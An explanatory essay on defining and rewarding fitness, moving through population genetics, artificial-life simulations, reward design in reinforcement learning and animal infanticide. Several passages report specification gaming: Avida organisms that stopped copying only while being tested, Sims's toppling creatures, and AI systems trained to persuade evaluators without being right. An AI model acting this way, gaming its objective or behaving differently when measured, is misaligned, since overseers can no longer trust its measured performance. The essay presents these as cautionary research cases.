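# Why Reproduction Cannot Be Rewarded Directly: Cheating, Sex and Groups in the Definition of Fitness

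## What would it mean to reward reproduction?

Rewarding reproduction means giving a creature or a computer program credit for leaving offspring. In the simplest version, a program controls a simulated animal that can eat, mate and die in an artificial world, and the animal earns one point for each offspring. Animals with more points then get some advantage, or learn to repeat whatever earned them the points. The idea draws on three fields. Evolutionary biologists study fitness, a measure of success in leaving descendants or copies of genes. Artificial life researchers build populations of programs that reproduce, vary and compete. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a number that measures how well it is doing.

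Leaving offspring is only roughly what biologists mean by fitness, so a reward of one point per offspring can go wrong even though it looks safe. Explaining why takes a little genetics.

### Genes, copies and selection

A gene, the basic unit of inheritance, is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that helps to specify some trait. Most genes come in more than one version. According to the *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), an allele is one version of the DNA sequence at a given place, and an animal inherits two alleles at each place, one from each parent. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. A parent passes on its alleles through eggs or sperm, which each hold one set of chromosomes, while the parent's other cells hold two.

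The biologist Richard Dawkins chose "replicator" as a more general word than "gene" and defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains how he distinguished replicators from "vehicles", the bodies that replicators build and that help them multiply. A gene is a replicator, but a rabbit is a vehicle because sexual reproduction breaks up its genotype and assembles a new one from two half-sets of genes.

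Selection is a change in what is common in a population, and it happens because some variants leave more copies than others. The arithmetic is short. Take a population of creatures that reproduce without sex, half of them carrying allele A and half allele B. Let each A-carrier leave three surviving offspring and each B-carrier two, all with the parent's allele. If p is A's share of the population, and w_A and w_B are the average numbers of surviving offspring, then A's share in the next generation is

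p × w_A / (p × w_A + (1 − p) × w_B).

A's share rises from one half to 60 per cent after one generation and about 88 per cent after five. Nobody rewarded A, and each creature kept the allele it inherited throughout its life. Only the proportions changed. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, makes this point to correct the common misreading that individual organisms adapt themselves to their surroundings. Gregory adds that the process cannot look ahead, so the chance that a trait will become useful later does not help it spread now.

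The two w's are fitnesses in one plain sense. A biologist calculates them by observing who leaves what offspring. They describe the process but play no part in it.

Biologists have never settled on one definition of fitness. Gregory compares eight textbook definitions, and their differences would matter to anyone trying to program one of them. One definition is the number of offspring an individual leaves after one generation. Another is the average contribution of an allele or genotype to the next generation or to later ones. A third is lifetime reproductive success relative to others, corrected for age at breeding and for crowding. A fourth substitutes a score on some measure that should correlate with genetic contribution.

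Rewarding reproduction requires deciding when to count offspring. An oyster may release as many as 114 million eggs in one spawn, yet in a stable population each pair leaves, on average, two young that go on to breed. Here, a point per egg would give 57 million times the reward of a point per breeding adult. Having more offspring can also reduce success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a bird whose large brood starves on an amount of food that would have kept a smaller brood alive. Philosophers who tried to define fitness as a tendency to leave more offspring had to add an exception for this case, then more for others, and according to the encyclopedia the list of exceptions is probably endless.

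### Three things the phrase can mean

"Rewarding reproduction" can refer to natural selection, to an experimenter's breeding programme, or to a number that an animal learns from during its life. People easily confuse these, partly because "fitness" is used in all three.

Natural selection works without scoring organisms, even inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who evolve programs, describes worlds with no target or explicit fitness function, where digital organisms compete for processor time or for memory in which to write their copies. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, built a very small world of this kind, a row of 32 cells. At every time step each organism has some chance of replicating. If it does,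 a mutated copy goes into one of the two neighbouring cells, provided that cell is empty. An organism that meets the condition for death disappears, freeing its cell. In one experiment each organism was a small neural network that had to balance a pole on a cart, and it died when the pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 time steps on average. Some time after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies soon filled the row.

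Schmidgall and Hays wrote no reward, but they still got odd results. In their version of the video game Pong, an organism died when its opponent scored a point. The population evolved to keep the paddle still at a spot where the opponent always returns the ball, so the rally never ends and nobody wins. Schmidgall and Hays had still used their own judgement as designers when they decided what counted as death.

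A fitness function works differently. An experimenter writes a formula, the computer scores every individual with it, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. Lehman and colleagues compare it to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses. Under the opening proposal, the experimenter would let the simulated animals live out their lives, count each one's offspring, and breed from those with the highest counts. Births in the simulated world would earn points, but genes would be passed on only in the experimenter's separate breeding step. An animal whose young all died within a minute could therefore still have the top score and become the ancestor of everything in the next round.

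In reinforcement learning, reward works within a single life. At each time step, the agent (the program that acts) receives a number from its environment. Its learning procedure adjusts its policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, to raise the total reward it can expect over the long run. This does not change the genotype, if the agent has one. Rewarding reproduction in this sense means sending an animal +1 when it gives birth, after which it does more of whatever tends to lead to that signal. Researchers have tried subtler rewards. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes one meant to make learning agents maximise their evolutionary fitness, while acknowledging that no such function is defined anywhere in nature. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) rewards an agent for every related genotype still alive, weighted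 by its similarity to the agent's own.

Yaeger, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes an artificial world, built at Apple Computer, that starts under a fitness function and ends under natural selection. Creatures with neural-network brains roam a flat plane, where they eat, fight and mate, and each child's genes are a mixture of its two parents' genes. The first creatures have random genomes, and many such populations would die out. So when numbers fall below a set minimum, the program makes a new random creature, crosses two from a table of the highest scorers, or occasionally brings back the best creature so far. The score, which Yaeger calls an ad hoc fitness function, gives credit for eating, mating, living out the full life span, dying with energy in reserve and moving, with an adjustable weight on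 each. Once the creatures keep up their own numbers through births, the program stops creating them, and from then on, Yaeger writes, "there is no fitness function except survival". The program can still compute the score, but only for displays such as the one showing the brains of the five "fittest" creatures. Some runs never needed the scoring phase, and Yaeger counted the runs that never left it as unsuccessful.

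No PolyWorld creature ever received a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, although Yaeger writes that the score "rewards" organisms for eating and mating. Their brains changed during life by a Hebbian rule, which adjusts the connection between two neurons according to whether both are active together, and the score does not appear in that rule. A creature that ate a lot had a better chance of becoming a parent through the program's table, but the score did not train it to eat more.

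### Two ways to fail

An objective is the quantity a designer writes down for a program to maximise. It is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. PolyWorld's score contains several proxies. Creatures earn credit for mating, which is a step towards producing a descendant, and for moving, presumably because a creature that never moves seldom meets food or a mate.

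A designer can write down the wrong objective. Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures Lehman and colleagues describe, wanted block bodies to evolve ways to move on land, and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. They scored well because a toppling tall body covers ground quickly for a few seconds, and some added a somersault to go further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls specifying the wrong objective "goal misspecification" and gives a case from current AI systems, in which feedback on answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often.

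The other failure, usually called goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the objective is exactly what the designer wanted. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that it was rewarded if and only if it got the coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training had always meant getting the coin.

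A practical way to tell them apart is to check the score when the behaviour goes wrong. Sims's falling creatures had high scores, while the coin agent earned nothing as it ran past the coin.

Both failures can occur in a simulated animal. If the designer gives one point per birth, the animal may produce young and then abandon them. It still gets the points, so the objective was wrong. If the designer instead rewards only grandchildren that reach adulthood, but potential mates gather at the water in every training world, the animal may simply learn to go to water. In a world where mates gather elsewhere, it would then stay by the water and have no grandchildren, even though the reward was correct. The same animal can have both faults, and correcting the reward formula will not fix the second.

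### Wrong for what?

A score can be wrong only relative to some purpose. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines an objective as misspecified relative to the goal that the developer implicitly intends, and adds that such goals are vague and leave many edge cases unstated. One point per egg is a good score for a fish farmer who sells caviar. PolyWorld's ad hoc function would be a poor measure of biological fitness, but Yaeger used it to keep a world populated until its inhabitants could breed on their own. For that purpose, it failed only in the runs where they never became able to do so.

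Suppose we want to reward an animal for whatever natural selection would favour in it, which is lasting success in spreading its genes. Giving it one point per offspring has three problems.

The first problem is cheating. An animal can collect its points when its young are born and then lose, neglect or eat them. PolyWorld produced colonies of what Yaeger called "indolent cannibals", which stayed close to their parents and offspring and mated with, killed and ate one another.

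Sex is another problem for rewarding reproduction. A child of two parents carries only half of each parent's alleles, in a combination that neither parent had, so an animal gets the point for reproducing without having copied itself.

Groups are the third problem. A sterile worker bee that dies defending its hive has no offspring, so it scores zero, even though its death may do more to spread its alleles than anything else it could have done.

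## What goes wrong when births are counted?

Suppose one parent bears two young and rears both to adulthood, while another bears five and loses all five to predators. A count of births scores the second parent higher, five to two, even though none of its young survive. If each parent represents half the population and has its own allele, the selection formula with w = 2 for the first and w = 0 for the second gives the first parent's allele a frequency of 1 after one generation. An experimenter who bred only from the top scorers would instead keep the allele for losing young and eliminate the other.

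A learning agent can learn the same behaviour even without predators. Suppose bearing a young animal takes 5 time steps and rearing it takes another 20. In 100 steps, an agent that rears all its young has four of them and earns four points. An agent that abandons every newborn earns twenty, because rearing takes time and earns no points.

### The cannibals of PolyWorld

The best-known story about wasted young is PolyWorld's "indolent cannibals". Its details depend on how energy moved around in that world, and they differ a bit from the usual account of a cheated score.

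Yaeger's creatures mate when their bodies overlap and both have a sufficiently active mating neuron. A fight also requires overlap, but only one creature has to start it. Each creature has two stores of energy. An attack drains only the store called health energy, and when that reaches zero the victim dies and becomes a piece of food. The food contains whatever energy was in the other store, so a creature killed in a fight can still leave a lot of food.

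In early versions of the program, parents gave up no energy when they bred, but each newborn still started with a good supply, so every birth added new energy to the world. The cannibals were most common in these runs. On *Polyworld Movies*, a later web page of recordings, Yaeger recalls getting no other kind of population for a while, "to the point that it began to worry me".

Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of staying at home was a ready supply of mates. He had tested whether the creatures were farming their children for meat by removing all the food that a death normally leaves behind, and the same colonies still appeared. His conclusion makes sense in a world where two creatures must touch to breed and a wanderer may not meet anyone for a long time. Farming is the natural guess, though, and the story spread in that form. Boing Boing mentions mates only as a way to make more edible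 children, describing a species that spent its time "mating in order to produce new children which could be eaten".

The test shows that colonies could form without the creatures eating the dead, but it doesn't rule out that corpses helped when they were present. Yaeger gives no figures for how often colonies formed with and without them. Births may also have supplied free energy. If newborns in the test runs still started with a full store of energy, which Yaeger does not specify, births alone could presumably have sustained a colony for a long time, since a newborn can mate before it has eaten. In his later account on the web page, Yaeger calls the creatures "more like lazy, umm, maters" and adds that children had become an excellent source of energy.

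Lists of misbehaving AI systems often include the cannibals as a case of specification gaming, which *Specification gaming examples in AI* defines as a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to do what the designer intended. The cannibals fit this definition only loosely. The credit for mating in PolyWorld's start-up score may have helped them get established, but it no longer mattered once they kept up their own numbers. After that, the only standard left was survival and breeding, and they met it, so the mistake was in the world's physics. The story is still a fair warning about birth counts, because a designer who awarded one point per birth in that world would have seen high scores from these colonies.

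To fix this, Yaeger made the parents supply the child's energy. A gene now sets the fraction of its energy that each parent gives, and the child starts life with the sum. If two parents give 30 units each, the child starts with 60, and whoever kills and eats it gets back at most 60, minus what the child has used and the energy spent on fighting and eating. The two parents together can only lose energy this way, although one could still gain at the other's expense by getting to the child first. Yaeger reports in his paper that the behaviour shrank to occasional flare-ups near the corners of the world, where creatures with poor motor skills tend to collect. On the later page, he recalls seeing clusters and moving swarms after the change, but no more static colonies.

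The program also plots the difference between food energy going in and food energy coming out, as a fraction of their sum. This figure should settle at zero in a world that conserves energy, so it can reveal a free source of energy that would have shown up in a birth count only as an increase.

### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

PolyWorld's fault lay in the world's rules, but a count can also go wrong because of where the experimenter does the counting. Lehman and colleagues give an example from Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. A program that performs certain tasks on its input numbers runs faster, and so copies itself sooner.

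Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations without their also evolving to copy faster. He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure how fast it replicated there. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This test measured reproduction to penalize it, not reward it, so copying speeds should have stayed constant.

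Ofria tested mutants in a separate environment and deleted those that copied quickly there. Copying rates in the population stayed level for a while, then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that happened to stop copying when those inputs appeared had passed the test, gone back into the population and copied quickly.

He then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the ordinary environment. This helped, but speeds still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of looking slow during the test. If it passes, it can copy faster from then on. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies inherited the habit without being tested. A line that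 grows 10 per cent faster per generation than its neighbours makes up for the loss of half its founders in about eight generations, so this one-off risk does little to hold it back.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, as the experiment ran, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. He now measured the organisms in the world where they lived, so there was no separate test to pass. Lehman and colleagues report this as an anecdote and give no rates, so it is hard to say how large the effect was. It does suggest a way to repair the birth count. Following the lineages of the two parents at the start of this section would show that five births had produced no lasting lineage.

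### Taking a point off for each death

Following whole lineages takes a lot of bookkeeping. A cheaper repair is to give the parent +1 for each birth and −1 whenever one of its offspring dies. Write n_t for the number of its offspring alive at time t. The reward for one step is then n_(t+1) − n_t, and over T steps the rewards add up to

(n_1 − n_0) + (n_2 − n_1) + … + (n_T − n_(T−1)) = n_T − n_0.

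Each count in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the change in head count. The parent whose five young died gets 0, and the parent with two survivors gets 2. A colony that produced and ate a thousand young would be rewarded only for those still alive when the counting stopped.

Subtracting a point when an offspring dies cancels the point given for its birth only if a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. Most reinforcement learning procedures instead multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for each step of delay, partly to keep the total finite when an agent's life has no fixed end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a birth now adds 1 point and a death ten steps later subtracts only 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the parent keeps about 0.65 of a point for an offspring that has died.

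That is enough to bring back the original mistake. If both parents bear all their young at once and the predators come ten steps later, the five lost young are worth 5 × 0.65, or about 3.26 points, while the survivors are worth 2. The wasteful parent scores higher whenever the predators take at least five steps to arrive. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases this threshold to 51 steps, which helps only in a world where young die quickly.

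A little algebra shows where the 0.65 comes from. Writing γ for the discount factor, the discounted total over an endless life is

(1 − γ) × (n_1 + γ n_2 + γ² n_3 + …) − n_0.

With γ = 0.9, the parent in effect receives a tenth of a point per step for each living offspring, and later steps count for less. A large, short-lived brood can therefore bring more reward than a small one that lasts. Rewarding living offspring is still reasonable, and some published rewards for gene copies also give an agent reward at every step for its living relatives.

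### Removing the gain, and the lesson with it

An exact fix for the leftover 0.65 comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise be slow to find. Shaping had a poor record at first. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, so it drove around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest, much as a parent rewarded for each birth loses nothing when the young die.

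The paper that Klassen was presenting, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, sets out a form of extra reward that cannot do this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the world. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ is like height on a hill. The agent earns points as it climbs and loses them as it descends, with γ adjusting for the delay, so it gains nothing from a round trip.

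Let Φ be the number of living offspring, with γ = 0.9 as before. A first birth takes the potential from 0 to 1 and earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On each later step with that offspring alive, the parent gets 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. When the offspring dies, the parent gets 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. If the death comes ten steps after the birth, the discounted total is 0.9 for the birth, minus about 0.55 for the nine steps in between, minus about 0.35 for the death, which is exactly zero. This scheme removes the tenth of a point per step that the parent earned under the simpler one.

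But the same sum comes to zero for the good parent. Two young that never die add 1.8 at birth and then subtract 0.2 at every later step, which comes to −1.8 after discounting. The total telescopes again, to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Over a long life the agent's total therefore approaches −Φ(s_0), which depends only on its starting state and is the same whether it rears its young, eats them or never has any.

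| Score | Five young, eaten after ten steps | Two young that survive |
|---|---|---|
| One point per birth | 5 | 2 |
| +1 per birth, −1 per death, no discounting | 0 | 2 |
| +1 per birth, −1 per death, discount factor 0.9 | 3.26 | 2 |
| Potential-based, discount factor 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

This is not a defect in the theorem, because Ng and his co-authors meant F as an addition to a reward that already expresses what the designer wants. They proved that adding it leaves the best policies unchanged. Their proof uses Richard Bellman's equation, which links the best achievable value of an action to the reward for the next step and the best value from the state after that. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same kind of equation for the new reward. As Klassen notes, the value of every policy shifts by the same −Φ(s), so the order of the policies does not change. If the original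 reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie both before and after F is added.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. An agent given only these rewards may therefore favour actions that lead to young at first, but it will lose this preference with more experience.

Could some cleverer extra reward remove the gain from wasted births and still teach parenting? Not with the same guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse: apart from rescaling the reward, any change that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the world. Nor does having many animals in the world get round the problem. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping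 for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents learning at once, where shaping leaves the Nash equilibria alone. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own.)

With γ = 1, the potential-based reward is just +1 per birth and −1 per death. This scheme ranks the two parents correctly in the table only because their runs end in different states. Without discounting, the theorem requires every run to finish in the same final state, but a simulation that stops at a fixed time leaves some parents surrounded by young and others alone. If the simulation instead ran until all the offspring had died of old age, every parent would score zero.

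So a designer still has to choose the underlying reward. In one of the experiments Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and loses a point per step until it reaches the far corner. The potential is an estimate of how much further it has to go. The point lost per step defines the task, and the potential only speeds up the learning. Similarly, a designer who wanted an animal to have grandchildren that reach adulthood, for example, could use living young as a potential to give it some feedback during the long wait, but the underlying reward would have to be something other than living young.

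### Scoring against rivals

All these scores count only one parent's young, but natural selection depends on how that number compares with other parents'. In the selection formula, fitnesses of 0.3 and 0.2 change an allele's share exactly as 3 and 2 do, even though the population shrinks to a quarter of its size with the first pair. An apparent fix is to reward an agent for its share of all the young in the world.

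An agent scored on its share of all young can gain by killing its rivals' young. For example, an agent with 10 young whose rivals have 90 between them has a share of 10 per cent. If it can kill 45 of the rivals' young while losing one of its own, it then has 9 out of 54, or 16.7 per cent. Its share has risen by two thirds, though a score based on its own number of young would have fallen by one point. In the extreme case, an agent has a perfect score when its one surviving offspring is the only one left in the world.

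The effect of killing on an agent's share depends on who is in the comparison. If there were 10,000 young instead of 100, the same killings would lower the agent's share slightly, from 0.100 to 0.090 per cent, because most of the benefit would go to the thousands of competitors it had left alone. With these numbers, killing raises the agent's share only when there are fewer than 460 young in total. Scoring animals against a few neighbours therefore creates a much stronger incentive to kill than scoring them against a whole species.

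The forum thread *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* discussed whether selection is really relative. One participant answered that the original derivations use absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is only another way of writing it when population size is constant. That seems right. In a population of fixed size, an agent's share is its head count divided by a constant, so share and head count rank behaviours in the same order. The two rankings can differ when an agent can change the size of the population, for example by killing.

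A fixed population size, though, creates competition even without violence. PolyWorld limits the number of creatures. On *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger describes the "edge runners", which circled the border of the world and bred so fast that they soon reached this limit. Creatures with other habits could then no longer reproduce, because there was no room for their young.

### Infanticide in lions and langurs

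Real animals do kill their rivals' young. Male lions hold a pride for only about two years on average. A lioness whose cubs survive does not come into heat again until they are at least 18 months old, but one that loses her cubs starts mating within days or weeks. Killing small cubs when he takes over a pride lets a male father his own about eight months sooner, after allowing for cubs that would have died anyway.

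The explanation behind this calculation comes from Sarah Hrdy's fieldwork on Hanuman langurs, a South Asian monkey (Daly and Perry, 2022, *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*). At Abu in Rajasthan, a troop had one breeding male, and bachelors regularly tried to depose him. Whenever one succeeded, the nursing infants soon disappeared, and a few times Hrdy or a local informant saw the new male kill one. She proposed that when he killed an infant he was unlikely to have fathered, the mother could breed again while he was still in charge.

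Critics replied that the killings were a pathology, brought on by crowding or some other human disturbance. Daly and Perry think this never fitted the facts well, because males of several species stalk their victims systematically and choose which infant to attack and when. They conclude that no serious controversy remains about whether Hrdy's explanation applies to various species. Genetic evidence from langurs supports them. In all 16 cases where researchers had DNA from both the attacker and the infant, they ruled out the attacker as the father.

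The evidence from individual populations is less clear. Seven of the twelve killings recorded in langur troops around Jodhpur fitted Hrdy's account. Borries, in *Infanticide in seasonally breeding multimale groups of Hanuman langurs*, estimated that infanticide caused between 30.8 and 62.5 per cent of infant deaths in the first two years of life at Ramnagar in Nepal. The range is wide because the observers saw 25 attacks on 11 infants but only one killing, and had to infer the rest. *Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs* describes a death among snub-nosed monkeys that may have been partly accidental. A new male seized an infant, the females jumped on him, and he wounded it while trying to catch it as it fell. Its mother was soliciting the male less than two hours after it died.

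Males seem to kill young more to gain access to females than to limit rivals, so infanticide is not a close parallel to the agent that goes from 10 to 16.7 per cent. *The scent of infanticide risk* lists both benefits to the killer: it gains access to the female, and it limits the success of the male whose young it killed. If limiting rivals were enough, males should kill about as readily in species whose females can't breed again until the next season. Lukas and Huchard, in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, compared 260 mammal species and found infanticide by males in 119 of them. It occurred in 76 per cent of the species without an annual breeding cycle and in 28 per cent of those with one. It was also more common where a few males father most of the young and keep their position only briefly.

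That pattern suggests that the main benefit to the male is more future offspring of his own, although the 28 per cent still need explaining. One possible explanation, which *Risking infanticide or losing precious time* calls the resource competition hypothesis, is that killers gain food or nesting sites for themselves or their young. If the main benefit is more offspring of his own, going back to absolute scores does not remove the incentive to kill. A male lion scored only on the number of his own surviving cubs, regardless of anyone's share, would still gain by killing the cubs he finds when he arrives.

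## When, and over how many generations, should offspring be counted?

If only surviving young are counted, a parent who bore five and lost them all scores zero, but the count still depends on the age at which survival is measured. Alif, Dunning and colleagues (2022), in *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?*, followed house sparrows on Lundy, an island off south-west England. The birds in their analysis laid 2,054 eggs, of which 1,746 hatched. Only 881 chicks fledged, and 294 went on to breed, so counting hatchlings gives a total about six times as high as counting breeders. Published studies still differ on when to count. *Long-term fitness effects of the early-life environment in a wild bird population* counts only offspring that have themselves bred, while *Genome‐Wide Homozygosity Predicts Inbreeding Depression in the Hihi/Stitchbird* counts every chick still alive at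 about 21 days.

The result also depends on how long the parent is watched. A bird that raises three young this summer and then dies has more offspring this year than a bird that raises two, but the second bird has more overall if it raises two more in each of the next two summers. Biologists therefore often use lifetime reproductive success, the total number of offspring an individual produces in its life, counted at whatever stage is practical. It is probably the best simple score, but it leaves several things out.

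### Early young and late young

Suppose an early breeder has two young at age one and dies, while a late breeder has three at age two and dies. All the young survive and breed on the same schedule and in the same numbers as their single parent. The late breeder has the higher lifetime reproductive success, three to two. But the early breeder's line doubles every year, while the late breeder's triples every two years, or grows by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) per year. After six years, the early breeder has 64 living descendants and the late breeder has 27.

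The geneticist R. A. Fisher dealt with timing in 1930 by treating a life as a loan, in a passage quoted by Collins (2013), in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*. A newborn borrows one life and repays it with births. The growth rate of the population is the interest rate at which the repayments exactly cover the loan. In yearly steps, if l_x is the chance of living to age x and b_x the number of births at that age, the yearly growth factor λ is the number that satisfies

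l_1 b_1 / λ + l_2 b_2 / λ² + … = 1.

For the early breeder, 2/λ = 1, so λ is 2. For the late breeder, 3/λ² = 1, so λ is again about 1.73. The fraction 1/λ works like the discount factor in reinforcement learning, but the designer can't choose it freely because it depends on the population's growth rate. If the population doubles every year, a birth when the parent is two counts for a quarter as much as the parent's own birth, so the late breeder's three young together count for only 0.75 as much.

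No population doubles for long. If crowding kills half of all newborns, the early breeder leaves one surviving offspring and its line does not grow, while the late breeder leaves 1.5 and its line grows by a factor of 1.22 a year. The late breeder's line grows faster whenever fewer than three quarters of newborns survive. The lifetime count therefore ranks the two correctly in the crowded world, though it was wrong in the empty one. Alif and colleagues recommend a growth-rate measure for growing populations and a lifetime count for stable ones. In a shrinking population, the interest rate in Fisher's analogy is negative, so late births are worth more than early ones.

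The two scores can also disagree in real animals. In *Transgenerational fitness effects of lifespan extension by dietary restriction in Caenorhabditis elegans*, nematode worms on a restricted diet averaged 129.6 offspring if their parents had been on the same diet and 69.7 if their parents had eaten freely. But the first group's reproduction peaked on day 5 instead of days 1 and 2, and its growth-rate score was lower, 2.00 against 2.19.

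### Good years and bad years

Suppose a lineage triples in one generation, shrinks to 0.3 of its size in the next, and keeps alternating. Its size is multiplied by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 every two generations, so its sustained growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, √0.9, or about 0.95. The arithmetic mean, 1.65, would wrongly imply rapid growth. After 20 generations the lineage has about 35 per cent of its original numbers, and one that only replaced itself would have overtaken it.

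If good and bad generations come at random, with equal odds, the expected size after 20 generations is 1.65^20, or about 22,000, times the starting size, while a typical lineage still shrinks to about a third of its starting size. A few lineages with unusually many good generations account for nearly all of the expected size. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) gives a milder case from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, in which a population has a 90 per cent chance each year of growing by a factor of 1.1 and a 10 per cent chance of falling to 0.3 of its size. Its expected size rises by 2 per cent a year, but the population is virtually certain to die out eventually.

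This is a problem for a reward, because standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected total and would take the gamble. Averaging the logarithm of the growth factor avoids the problem by ranking lineages by their geometric means. But it doesn't work as a score for one parent, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and many sensible parents end up with no surviving young.

Luck that affects each parent independently has a smaller effect. Sober describes a bird whose nest has a one in ten chance of escaping predators. It can lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two, and either way it can expect one survivor. It loses everything 90 per cent of the time with one nest and 81 per cent with two, so selection favours two. The geneticist John Gillespie's approximation for fitness here is the expected number of offspring minus the variance divided by N, the population size, so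 the penalty for risk is serious among a handful of birds but almost vanishes among thousands. The fitness of one bird's choice therefore depends on how many other birds there are, including birds it never meets.

### Sons and daughters

Some differences between parents don't show up until their grandchildren are born. If 80 females and 20 males produce 160 young, females average two each and males eight, because every offspring has one mother and one father. At those averages, a mother of four daughters can expect eight grandchildren and a mother of two sons can expect sixteen, even though the first mother has twice as many children. *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* (Borger, Komdeur and colleagues, 2023) uses the same four-to-one sex ratio to explain why biologists can't simply add up different kinds of offspring.

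Fisher used this reasoning to explain why most species produce about as many males as females. When one sex is scarce, parents inclined to produce it have more grandchildren, so their genes spread and the scarce sex becomes commoner. The advantage fades as the ratio approaches one to one. (Strictly, the balance is in what parents spend on each sex, so if sons cost more to rear there should be fewer of them.)

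Darwin published the core of the argument in 1871, though Fisher usually gets the credit, and removed it from his second edition (Osborne, 1996, *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*). Osborne found no direct evidence of why he removed it, but suspects haste. Grafen (2006), in *A theory of Fisher’s reproductive value*, thinks Darwin may have noticed a gap in the argument, since nobody yet knew that both parents contribute equally to each offspring.

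A designer could count grandchildren instead. That would also catch the fruit-fly mutation grandchildless, whose carriers have a normal number of young, all sterile. But Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, add that other species have mutations that end in sterility dozens of generations later. Whatever fixed number of generations the designer picks, some mutation could take effect one generation later. The geneticist John Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of having descendants in the very long run, and suggested 100 million years.

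Sober sees less of a conflict here. One trait can be fitter over a single generation and another over a thousand, just as one baby can have the better chance of reaching 20 and another the better chance of reaching 60, without paradox. That seems right as a point about definitions, but a designer who needs a single number for fitness must still choose a time span.

### Reproductive value

Fisher's own way round the problem was to give different kinds of offspring different weights. The reproductive value of a class of individuals, such as two-year-olds or males, is the expected contribution of one member of that class to the gene pool of the distant future. Let a_ij be the number of class-i individuals that one class-j individual adds to the next time step, counting itself if it survives. The reproductive values v then satisfy

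v_j = (v_1 a_1j + v_2 a_2j + …) / λ.

An animal's reproductive value is the total value of the individuals it will leave at the next time step, including itself if it survives, adjusted for population growth. Only the ratios between values matter, so one of them can be set to 1.

Borger and colleagues work through a case with two ages and no sex, counting only young that reach age one. One-year-olds leave 0.5 young on average and have a one in four chance of reaching age two. Two-year-olds leave 2 young and die. Expected lifetime output is 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the population is constant and λ is 1. If a one-year-old has a value of 1, a two-year-old has a value of 2 because it leaves two one-year-olds. These values are consistent, since the one-year-old's value works out to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.

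These weights can determine whether a risk is worth taking. If a one-year-old could have 0.1 more young by giving up 0.04 of its chance of survival, it would gain 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and lose 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, a net gain of 0.02. If it had to give up 0.06 instead, it would lose 0.12, which is more than it would gain, so the risk would not be worth taking.

The same method applies to sons and daughters. Since every offspring has one parent of each sex, all males together have the same reproductive value as all females together. With 20 males and 80 females, each male therefore has four times the reproductive value of each female. Grafen cites Fisher's remark that weighting a single generation in this way is equivalent to looking an indefinite number of generations ahead, so a score given in the next generation can, in principle, account for all later ones.

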